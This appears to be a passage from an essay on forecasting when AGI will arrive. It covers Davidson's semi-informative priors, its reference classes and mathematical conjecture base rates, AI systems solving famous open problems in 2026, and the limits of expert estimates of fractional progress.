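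He sets the first-trial probability for these trials by asking how fast research usually grows. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by an average of 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2014. If AI research had grown at that rate, he would want the same forecast as before. But the number of AI papers grew by about 11 percent a year over two decades, so AI goes through roughly two and a half typical years of research in each calendar year. The 64 failures become about 159, and the sixteen years to 2036 become about 40. The formula gives 40/498, or 8 percent. This is twice the calendar-year estimate rather than two and a half times, because faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances.

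When trials are measured in computing power, each trial is a 1 percent increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson counts from the amount one dollar bought in 1956 to the amount used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at a cost of about $4.6 million. The price of computing fell by a factor of 100 billion in that time, so the total increase is about 59 doublings.

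Davidson then converts growth in computing power into years of research. OpenAI had found that, over seven years, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 doublings in efficiency. Total researcher-years doubled about once in that time, so Davidson takes five doublings of computing power to equal one doubling of research. The growth in computing power up to 2020 then counts as about 193 typical years of research. If computing becomes 100 times cheaper by 2036 and the largest training run then costs $100 million, the further growth counts as 37 typical years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7 percent. If the largest run costs $100 billion, the further growth counts as 69 years, and the chance is 12 percent.

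The exchange rate between computing power and research is the weakest part of this calculation. It comes from one test of image recognition, and Davidson notes that it may give research too little weight, because researchers do more than reduce the computing power that existing methods need. If a doubling of computing power counted as much as a full doubling of research, the two estimates would be 13 and 22 percent.

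Davidson also tries starting points from biology. One gives AGI even odds by the time a training run uses as much computation as all the nervous systems in the history of animal evolution, which he puts at 10^41 operations. He starts counting only at 10^21 operations, enough to run a human brain for two weeks. GPT-3 had passed that mark by a factor of about 300, so he counts very few failures. This version gives about 17 percent by 2036, even though its target is very distant. Davidson averages this with three other estimates and gets an estimate of 15 percent based on computing power.

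His main results for the probability of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, are below. The low, central and high columns assume first-trial probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 300 and 1 in 100 when a trial is one calendar year, and equivalent probabilities for the other kinds of trial.

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
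| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central and high figures for computing power are so high partly because they already give half their weight to a late start.

Davidson's overall estimate of 8 percent combines the three kinds of trial with equal initial weights and reserves a tenth of the weight for AGI being impossible. Cautious choices throughout give 1 percent, and bold ones give 18 percent. By Epoch AI's reading of his curve, the probability reaches 10 percent around 2044 and 50 percent only after 2100. Davidson set the weights by intuition and expects other people to get different results from the same method. His range of 1 to 18 percent covers the inputs he considers reasonable but not the evidence he left out.

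### Did the early attempts have any chance?

All these calculations assume that every trial has the same chance of success. The hazard rate falls over time only because the forecaster doesn't know that chance and lowers their estimate of it after each failure.

In a LessWrong discussion of Davidson's method, one commenter called this assumption obvious nonsense. It implies that each failed year leaves the field in the same position as before, as if nobody had learned anything. The commenter argued that for any particular invention, the first attempts had essentially no chance and later ones had little more, until the prerequisites were in place and success became almost inevitable.

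Another commenter replied that many models of innovation treat each paper, patent or experiment as a lottery ticket with about the same chance of winning. The objector answered that winning in those models means having any impact, such as being cited, whereas AGI is one goal chosen in advance. The defender disagreed, arguing that "AI" names whatever turns out to work, and nobody could have said in 1956 what that would be.

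They then argued about the light bulb, for which Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant materials as filaments before carbonized cotton thread worked. The defender pointed out that Edison would have succeeded at once if he had happened to try cotton first, so each test was like a lottery ticket. The objector replied that thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without making an electric bulb, whereas by Edison's time there were dozens of working designs and the first patent was about forty years old. A constant chance of success per attempt might describe Edison's own search, but not the whole history of attempts.

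The objector has the stronger argument in this exchange, because Davidson's count covers the field's whole history. But the objector accepted treating research as a series of trials and disputed only the assumption that each trial has the same chance of success. Another user pointed out that Davidson had tested what happens without that assumption.

Davidson agrees that it is unrealistic but defends his results in three ways. One is that a forecaster who thinks AGI was impossible in the first ten years can start counting in 1966. He admits that this helps only partly, because the chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero.

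He also built models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. In these models, the yearly chance of AGI starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. He set them to give the same chance of AGI in the first hundred years as the simple model, and after about fifty years their yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple model's. The results are close because he makes no assumption about how many steps remain, so the next step could be the last.

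Davidson's broadest defence is that the results come from the inputs, and that any other reasonable curve with the same inputs would change the estimate for 2036 by less than a factor of two. He calls this argument inconclusive, and it fails for a forecaster who expects AGI by a fixed date. Suppose someone in 1956 was sure that AGI would arrive within 100 years and thought every year equally likely. Both this person and Davidson's method with N = 100 give the first year a 1 in 100 chance. By the end of 2020, this person has 36 years left, 16 of them before the end of 2036, so the chance of AGI by then is 16/36, or 44 percent. Davidson's method gives 8.9 percent. His own comparison lists 16 percent for an even spread, but that is the chance as seen from 1956, before 64 years had passed without AGI.

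Each failure makes success in the next year less likely, unless you have a deadline, in which case it makes success more likely. Davidson accepts that his method doesn't suit people with a deadline, but thinks that someone who had been in isolation since 1956 would have no good reason to set one. That seems right, though someone who has followed AI research might have a reason if they can see that the prerequisites are nearly complete.

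If the objector is right and AGI had no chance in any year up to 2026, none of the 70 failures counts, and with N = 300 the estimate for 2036 rises from 2.6 percent to 10/309, or 3.2 percent. The change is small because the low estimate came mainly from the starting assumption of 1 in 300. The objection makes a large difference only if the prerequisites for AGI are now in place, as they were for the light bulb by Edison's time. For even odds by 2036, the chance of success in 2027 would have to be 1 in 11. A forecaster who believes this would need to support it with evidence of what AI systems can do now, or of how quickly similar technologies arrived once their prerequisites were in place.

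## Which past efforts resemble the effort to build AGI

Davidson's first-trial probability of 1 in 300 does more to keep his estimate low than the 64 failed years do. He based that probability on four reference classes and a good deal of judgment, and he calls all his arguments from these classes fairly weak. He picked classes that gave him a usable number, which aren't necessarily the ones most like AGI. He thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

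Most of the classes suggest a chance of success within some number of years, which the forecaster must convert into a first-trial probability. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success within the first 100 years is 100/(N + 99). That equals 25 percent when N is 301, so the first-trial probability is about 1 in 300. Similarly, a 50 percent chance within 50 years gives 1 in 51, and a 3 percent chance within 100 years gives about 1 in 3,200.

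### Ambitious technologies that succeeded

Davidson thinks the most relevant class is ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. By feasible he means that a large share of experts think it will eventually be possible, and a reasonable share think it may be possible within decades. His supplement on this class, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists these successes:

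| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1895, electrons and energy quanta unknown | 1970, standard model of particle physics | 75 |
| 1930, strong nuclear force unknown | 1945, atomic bomb | 15 |
| 1789, Lavoisier's definition of an element | 1871, Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
| 1927, role of DNA unknown | 1957, relationship between DNA, RNA and proteins | 30 |
| 1927, role of DNA unknown | 2020, rapid DNA sequencing and gene editing | 93 |
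| 1900, folk remedies for infections | 1962, most of today's classes of antibiotics | 62 |
| 1900, no powered flight | 1969, moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
| 1945, first general-purpose digital computer | 2015, 3 billion internet users | 70 |
| 1881, first solar panel | 2017, 2.6 percent of the world's electricity | 136 |
| 1880, start of electrification | 1960, electrification of the US and Britain | 80 |
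| 1712, first commercial steam engine | 1860, 80 percent of US power | 148 |

The eleven cases, counting DNA twice, have a median of 75 years and a mean of 78. Davidson says a naive reading would suggest a first-trial probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50. His optimistic estimate is 1 in 50, for someone who thinks AGI resembles the faster cases. His conservative estimate is 1 in 300, and he considers anything below 1 in 3,000 overconfident.

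Four of the cases (computers, solar panels, electrification and steam) cover the time a technology took to spread once it already worked. Without them, the mean falls from 78 years to 61. Several of the others don't fit the description of the class because nobody was aiming at the end point when the period began. Physicists in 1895, for example, weren't trying to build the standard model, since they didn't know about most of the particles in it. Davidson recognizes a version of this problem, noting that a field that explores freely may be more likely to find something important than to reach a goal it set in advance, such as AGI.

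More seriously, the list contains only successes. Davidson chose the cases knowing how they had turned out, and he cuts his conservative estimate by a factor of three to allow for the missing failures. The size of that cut is a guess, but we can estimate how many failures his figure implies. Nine of the eleven cases took less than 100 years. If another 25 comparable fields had failed, nine out of 36 would have succeeded within a century, which matches his 25 percent. With 100 failures, the share would be 8 percent and the first-trial probability about 1 in 1,100; with none, they would be 82 percent and about 1 in 23. Nobody has counted the failures, so we don't know which of these figures is closest.

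Davidson gives two reasons to think AGI resembles the successes more than a randomly chosen project would. First, experts mostly consider it feasible, and the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist, at least in biological form. Second, a year counts as a trial only if a serious field is still working on the problem, and a hopeless field would probably not last long. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, since alchemists tried to turn lead into gold for centuries.

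His other reasons for caution are that AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list and that it may arrive as thousands of specialized systems. In that case, it could need several separate breakthroughs, and covering every human task could take more than a century.

### Technologies that fields are trying to build now

AGI is one of several transformative technologies that researchers are working on. In the discussion under *Report on semi informative priors for AI timelines*, a reader suggested that the same method should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age, and Davidson agreed. But if each of these had a good chance of arriving soon, we would expect several of them every decade, which isn't what usually happens.

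To set an upper limit on the first-trial probability, Davidson supposes that fields are now trying to build ten transformative technologies, and that fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, will arrive in the next ten years. Ten technologies over ten years make 100 trials, so the average hazard rate must be below 1 in 200. The first-trial probability can be higher, because years of failure have already lowered the hazard rate, and Davidson sets his conservative limit at 1 in 100. If he expects fewer than 0.25 arrivals, the limit is 1 in 300.

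He gives these numbers very little weight, since both the ten technologies and the expected arrivals are guesses. The limit also applies only to the average. Nine of the ten technologies could be very unlikely and the tenth quite likely, with the total still below 0.5. So a forecaster who thinks AGI has better prospects than immersive virtual reality can accept the limit and still give AGI a higher probability. The class is useful mainly as a check on people who apply a generous method to AGI that they wouldn't apply to anything else.

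### Technologies that transformed work and society

A common objection to expecting AGI soon is that it would change the world too much for that to be realistic. Davidson quantifies this objection by asking how often such changes have happened. AGI can't be more likely in a given year than transformative technology in general, so the frequency of such technologies sets another upper limit on its annual probability.

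Davidson assumes that there have been two technological transformations. Farming and industry are the obvious candidates, and two in the roughly 10,000 years since farming began would average 1 in 5,000 per year. But technology progressed far more slowly in the Stone Age than it does now, so Davidson assumes that the chance of a transformation in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This gives an upper limit of 1 in 130 per year for AGI.

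Two cases are so few that, by the usual statistical test, they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than a fifth of the estimate to about three times it. The number also depends on which events count. Adding the printing press and electricity gives a higher limit, while Davidson says that possibly no past technology had an impact comparable to AGI's. He still finds the class somewhat informative, because he thinks that technologies with a larger impact tend to be harder to develop.

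### Classes that reviewers proposed

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that first published Davidson's work, listed other reference classes that reviewers had suggested. One was "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Others were hard business problems, the time from a technology's conception to its realization, the gradual automation of jobs, and the growth of the world economy. Davidson wasn't sure what first-trial probabilities these classes would give.

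The ancient ambitions give a very low base rate. People have achieved one of the six, the moon landing. If they had wanted each for 3,000 years, that would be one success in a combined 18,000 years or so, far below Davidson's minimum of 1 in 3,000. But the moon landing is also on Davidson's list, where it took 69 years. It can therefore be used as evidence that ambitious goals take thousands of years or less than a lifetime, depending on whether we count from when people first wanted the goal or from the first practical attempts.

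The class of technologies that people conceived long before they built them has the same difficulty. The reviewers' examples are computers and flight. Computers took about a century, from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. Flight took more than two thousand years, from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, mostly because the Greeks had no engines. If the AGI effort began in 1956, it fits the computer example better, since people by then had machines to experiment on.

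Hard business problems would add cases where companies pay for the work and expect a return, which the other classes mostly lack. But companies also abandon projects quickly when the money runs out, so their failures might reflect investors' patience more than the difficulty of the problems. Automation and economic growth have no list of successes and failures, so a forecaster would instead extend a trend until it reached some level, such as machines doing 90 percent of today's jobs.

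### Notable mathematical conjectures

A conjecture is a proposed mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Mathematicians record when conjectures are proposed and settled, so conjectures provide much better data than technologies do. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written by Bergal for the research group AI Impacts, describes a list of conjectures that the group found on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The time to a solution fits a curve with a half-life of 117 years. On that curve, half of the conjectures are still open 117 years after someone proposed them, and a quarter after 234 years. This means that mathematicians solve 0.59 percent of the open conjectures each year, or about 1 in 170, the figure Davidson uses.

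The hard part of such an estimate is deciding how to count conjectures that are still open. AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medicine for including patients who are still alive when a study ends. Suppose mathematicians solved three conjectures after 20, 50 and 100 years, and three others are still open after 30, 80 and 150 years.

| Years since proposal | Conjectures still open just before | Solved | Estimated share still open |
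|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 50 | 4 | 1 | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 63% × 1/2 = 31% |

The 30-year-old conjecture counts in the first row but not in the second, because nobody knows yet whether it will still be open after 50 years. By this estimate, mathematicians solve 69 percent of such conjectures within a century. Leaving out the open conjectures would raise the share to 100 percent, with an average time to solution of 57 years. Counting them as permanent failures would lower it to 50 percent. The method assumes that mathematicians will solve young conjectures at the same rate as they solved older ones at the same age. If conjectures have become harder over time, the estimate will be too optimistic.

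A constant half-life means that a conjecture that has been open for 200 years is as likely to be resolved next year as one posed last week. Perhaps improvements in mathematics offset the drop in the rate that we might expect as the easy conjectures are resolved and the hard ones remain. A constant rate would give AGI a higher probability than Davidson's method, in which each failure lowers the rate. From the end of 2020, a steady 1 in 170 per year gives a 9.0 percent chance of AGI by 2036, while a first-trial probability of 1 in 170, lowered by 64 failures, gives 6.4 percent.

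Bergal lists several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the rate too high. They may also be more likely to remember especially hard conjectures, which would make the rate too low for conjectures in general. Very recent solutions are probably easier to remember as well, and parts of the curve rest on few cases. Nobody knows the net effect of these biases. The 117-year figure therefore applies to conjectures famous enough for Wikipedia, and it may be quite wrong for an ordinary open question in a research paper.

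Davidson considers mathematical conjectures the least informative of his four classes, despite the data available on them, because he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like developing AGI. A conjecture is a single statement that a proof settles on a particular day, whereas AGI covers thousands of tasks, needs expensive hardware and has no agreed test. Bergal applies the comparison only to open theoretical problems in AI, and only to the extent that they resemble problems in mathematics. If AGI requires solving several such problems, the time taken to resolve one conjecture will underestimate the time needed for AGI.

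The table below shows what each of the four classes contributes. The third column gives the chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, assuming yearly trials from 1956 and one virtual success.

| Class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies | 1 in 300 (conservative) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) | 4.2% to 12% | Most informative |
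| Technologies that fields are trying to build now | Below 1 in 100 (conservative) or 1 in 300 (aggressive) | Below 8.9% or 4.2% | Weakly informative |
| Transformative technologies | Below 1 in 130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
| Mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 6.4% | Least informative |

Davidson combined these by judgment, without a formula. His best guess of 1 in 300, "perhaps higher," equals his conservative estimate from the list of ambitious technologies, so it depends heavily on how many failures are missing from that list. Replying to a comment on his report, he granted that knowing AGI had not arrived by 2020 may have influenced his range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The first-trial probability is supposed to be what someone should have estimated in 1956. If later knowledge influenced the range, the method counts the failure to build AGI by 2020 twice, and the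 range is too low.

### How AI changed the rate in 2026

The conjecture data stop in 2020, when people did nearly all the work of finding proofs. In 2026, AI systems began to solve open problems in large numbers, including some of the most famous.

The early results were modest. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions before he died in 1996. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, a team led by Google DeepMind reported in January using its Gemini model to evaluate 700 conjectures the site listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

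On May 20 OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a plane with a given number of points. The model found a counterexample to the limit Erdős had proposed, which most mathematicians believed, using tools from a distant branch of mathematics. OpenAI published the solution with comments by nine leading mathematicians. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that if a person had submitted the solution, he would have recommended it to one of the field's top journals "without any hesitation".

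Anthropic's Claude Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, posted on July 19. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomial formulas to send each point in a space to another point. According to the conjecture, no two points can end up in the same place if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, the counterexample's determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three different points end up in the same place. Within a day, someone had checked the result in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof.

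On August 1 OpenAI announced ten more results from an unreleased model called Astra. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the prices it charged for an earlier model. One result extended work by the computer scientist Henry Yuen and solved a problem he had left open in 2016. About a month before the announcement, Yuen tried GPT-5.5 on the problem and made little progress.

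In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. OpenAI's verification of the 166-page paper took 17 hours, while Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to translate it into Lean.

OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on October 6, its largest release. Counts of what they contain differ slightly. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) gives Quanta Magazine's figure of 377 results, while "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..." (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew the three preprints the next day because of a sign error. "New Math from OpenAI" (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the company had given the model about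 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, so the model made at least some progress on about 9 percent of them.

On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, adds that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem the same day. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. It has no ordinary paper because, according to Torres, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, volunteers confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent checking programs accept it. Their statement, the Lean and Mathlib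 communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expresses "full confidence" in the proof.

### Comparing the old rate with the new one

The ratio of 9 percent to 0.59 percent, about fifteen, is an unreliable estimate of how much faster AI solves conjectures than people did, for several reasons. Some make the change look too large and others make it look too small.

The world's mathematicians together settled 0.59 percent of famous conjectures in a typical year. In one project, one model made progress on 9 percent of the problems, mostly after a single prompt. That progress includes partial results, which AI Impacts would not have counted. But the project lasted less than a year, and the model could have made many more attempts.

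Erdős problems also differ from the Wikipedia conjectures. They vary widely in difficulty and mostly belong to areas where language models do well. People were also solving them quickly before AI became much help. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from open to solved. Even if all of the nearly 1,000 problems listed by then had been open at the start, that would be about 7 percent a year. Some of those changes only recorded proofs that were years old, but the rate is still more than ten times that of the Wikipedia conjectures. A forecaster who compared AI's record on Erdős problems with AI Impacts's figure would credit AI with a speedup that came largely from the choice of problems.

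Old proofs also complicate the record of what AI has solved. At Christmas 2025, two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced that a language model had solved Erdős Problem 333. A few hours later, someone else found that Erdős had already resolved it in 1977.

The famous results come without a count of how many problems AI attempted. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success before it announced Astra's ten results, but he didn't say how many. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described AI's record in the spring as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures." A list of the unit distance problem, the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis has the same defect as Davidson's list of technologies, because someone chose the cases after they succeeded.

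The first problems that AI solves on a long list may also be the ones that are easiest for it. If so, the share it solves will fall once those are gone. But newer models may solve problems that Astra couldn't, and one year of data isn't enough to separate the two effects.

The Millennium Prize Problems allow a fairer comparison because the list, though short, was fixed before anyone knew the outcomes. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven problems and offered $1 million for each. Grigori Perelman solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in papers he posted in 2002 and 2003, and the other six were still open at the end of 2025. From 2000, the seven problems spent a total of about 160 years open, so one success works out to 0.6 percent a year for each problem. A single success can't establish a rate, but 0.6 percent is almost exactly the rate that the Wikipedia conjectures suggest.

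In 2026, AI helped solve two of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. At the old rate, the chance of at least two solutions in one year was about 1 in 2,000, so AI is a better explanation than luck. The list was chosen in advance, which removes most of the selection bias because the four problems still open count as failures. But we can't reliably estimate the new rate from this list, because two successes out of six could come from a true annual rate of 10 percent or 70 percent, and AI companies had good reason to target the most famous problems.

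### When a base rate stops applying

A base rate summarizes the results of a process, and it helps predict the next case only if that process hasn't changed. The conjectures were worked on by a limited number of mathematicians with limited time, each of whom knew a few areas well. Nobody could have predicted from the 117-year half-life that this would change, because the list of dates behind it didn't include how people found the proofs.

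When the method changed, many conjectures became easier to solve at once. After OpenAI announced Astra's ten results, Alpöge gave the same problems to Claude Fable, which solved five of them within a day. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used techniques related to the unit distance result to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture. A forecaster who had treated the conjectures as independent would have been wrong about all of them together. The 1 in 2,000 chance for the Millennium problems assumes this independence, which is one reason it is so low. A forecaster in 2025 who had allowed even a 5 percent chance of a new method that could solve a third of all famous problems in a year would have been much less surprised by the outcome.

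Davidson's list includes an older example from medicine. Someone in 1900 who extrapolated from how often doctors had found cures for infectious diseases would have expected very few in the following decades. But by 1962, researchers had discovered most of the antibiotic classes that doctors use today, each of which works against many infections.

After such a break, adding the new cases to the old ones doesn't help much. For the Millennium problems, the combined record is three successes in about 165 problem-years, or 1.8 percent a year. That is three times the rate before 2026 and about one-eighteenth of the rate in 2026, so it describes neither period. The short record since the change is a better guide, though it supports only a wide range. The human rate may no longer be measurable. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because he sees "no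 point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine.

People disagree about how much of this carries over to AGI. All four of Davidson's classes record research done by people, and those records may become as outdated as the 117 years if AI takes over much of AI research. Mowshowitz argues that this is likely, because in AI research, as in mathematics, a model can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. It can measure whether a change makes a program faster, much as it can use Lean to check a proof.

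The argument is good for the parts of AI research that have such a measure. It is weaker for AGI as a whole, which has to do many jobs where people can't check the result in 17 hours or agree on what a correct result would be. A forecaster therefore shouldn't multiply Davidson's 1 in 300 by whatever factor seems right for mathematics, but it would be just as unsafe to assume that 1 in 300 still holds because it fitted past research.

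## What reaching a subgoal says about the goal

The conjectures that AI settled in 2026 were also subgoals. Whether settling each one was progress toward AGI depends on how it is connected to that goal.

Some subgoals are necessary steps toward AGI, while others are only signs of progress. Long-term memory is necessary because a system that forgets within days what it learned can't do most jobs. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it. Employers don't need a system that can solve puzzles made of colored squares, but scores on such puzzles may rise along with abilities that employers do need.

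People have also set subgoals that they wrongly expected to take general intelligence. The usual example is chess, which in 1960 could easily have passed for a necessary step. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of positions, and it could do nothing else. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) adds Go and translation between hundreds of languages as tasks that are hard for people but turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Walking down a crowded sidewalk turned out to be much harder for machines.

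### When a success counts as evidence

Reaching a subgoal is evidence that AGI is near only to the extent that researchers were more likely to reach it if AGI is near than if it is far off. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving within ten years, then learns whether researchers reached some subgoal this year. The percentages in the table are invented.

| Subgoal | Chance of reaching it if AGI is near | Chance if AGI is far off | AGI is near, given success | AGI is near, given failure |
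|---|---|---|---|---|
| A task like chess | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| A sign of progress | 60% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| A step that must be in place by now if AGI is near | 100% | 50% | 33% | 0% |

Reaching the subgoal that is a sign of progress was three times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. That triples the odds that AGI is near from 1:4 to 3:4, which raises the probability from 20 to 43 percent.

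How impressive a feat is doesn't affect the forecast, so a win at chess can astonish everyone without changing it. Missing a necessary step can rule out an early date, but reaching it may be only weak evidence for one, because the next step could take another fifty years. A forecaster who would raise the estimate to 43 percent after a success has to lower it to 11 percent after a failure. Counting every success as a step toward AGI while ignoring the failures makes the estimate too high.

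### Asking experts how far they have come

Robin Hanson worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993. At a conference in 2012, he guessed that the part of the field he knew best, which uses probability, had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years. Other veterans there roughly agreed. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson turned this into a forecasting method, which divides twenty years by the share of the distance that experts think their subfield covered in that time. At 5 percent in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20/0.05 = 400 years, of which 380 are left.

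He kept asking experts until 2017. These are some of their answers, with the division worked out:

| Subfield | Expert | Share of the way in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings | Already past human level | 0 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie | 20% | 80 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 5% | 380 |
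| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Human-understandable explanation | Thore Husfeldt | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* did the division for his whole survey and got a median of 372 years from 2020. Mitchell's answer alone gives the same figure, since eight of her 380 years had passed by 2020.

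The division assumes that experts can measure the distance, and there is good reason to doubt that they can. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question, and their answers gave a median of only 36 years from 2020. The eight who had spent at least twenty years in their subfield gave 142 years, while those with less than ten years gave 24. Perhaps most of the progress was recent, or perhaps newcomers overrate what they have seen. The answers were also inconsistent. Those about machine learning as a whole implied 32 years and those about narrow subfields implied 44, although the whole field can hardly reach the goal before its subfields do.

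*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for the evaluation organization METR, says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Hanson's answer, as AI Impacts summarizes it, is that someone who doesn't know how much research remains, and doesn't expect it to come in big lumps, has good reason to think AGI is not five years away. That is a fair argument for starting with a low estimate, but it would hold even if nobody had ever said 5 percent, so it doesn't make the survey better evidence.

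The method also assumes a constant pace. Four of the nine experts who told Hanson about their field's pace said it was rising, and so did 67 percent of the researchers in 2016. A rising pace greatly shortens the estimate. Suppose a field has come 5 percent of the way in twenty years. At a constant pace, it needs another 380 years to reach the goal. If its pace doubles every twenty years, it covers another 10 percent in the next twenty years, then 20, then 40, and reaches the goal after about 68 years. If the pace doubles every ten years, it takes about 39.

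Some direct evidence now suggests that AI progress is accelerating. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, but that measure sets unusually tight limits, such as five attempts to submit working code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. None of these figures measures how much of the distance to AGI remains, but they make it hard to defend the assumption that progress is constant.

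The estimate also depends on which subfields must reach human level. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. If AGI means a system that can do virtually any cognitive task, nearly all the subfields would have to get there, which by Hall's answer would take more than 1,980 years. But one expert put robotic grasping at under 1 percent, and a system that does desk work doesn't need to grasp anything. AGI may also need subfields that don't exist yet.

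Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier. He wanted to avoid selection bias, because in hindsight anyone can draw a field's boundaries around whatever improved. The precaution is sensible, but it excludes newer lines of work. Nobody on his list was working on general-purpose language models, which later improved translation, programming and question answering together. Cardie's answer puts human-level language processing in about 2093, which looks much too late given what chatbots can do now.

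### The monkey and the moon

Deep Blue's admirers called it the first step of an AI revolution. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this kind of claim the "first-step fallacy," and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term. They meant the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum toward AI since its earliest programs, so that any improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying the first monkey to climb a tree made progress toward landing on the moon.

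A monkey that climbs a tree does get closer to the moon. A survey of monkeys could report how much of the distance they had covered, and the figures would rise with every taller tree. But the figures would be worthless as a forecast of when a monkey will reach the moon, because climbing trees doesn't lead to building a rocket.

Mitchell thinks the fallacy is still common, and that the names of tests encourage it. When a program beats people on a test with "reading comprehension" in its name, journalists report that computers read better than people, although the program may be using a shortcut that works only on that test.

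But Mitchell's examples also show how hard it is to recognize the fallacy at the time. Along with Deep Blue, she lists a description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence." Nobody turned Deep Blue into a translator or a programmer, but OpenAI built far more general systems by enlarging and further training the same sort of model as GPT-3. So it helps to ask whether the method that reached one subgoal also works on others. In 2021 it was unclear whether GPT-3's method would, and her doubts were reasonable.

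People make the opposite mistake when they discount each subgoal as soon as AI reaches it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, as a milestone that people had talked about for decades. When AI passed it, daily life went on much as before. Skeptics have named tasks they thought machines would never manage. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm couldn't move fast enough to play ping-pong. Engineers have since built robots that play it. *The AI Progress Paradox* predicted that AGI would take decades, but admitted that such a forecast felt foolhardy when AI kept doing things soon after somebody had called them far off.

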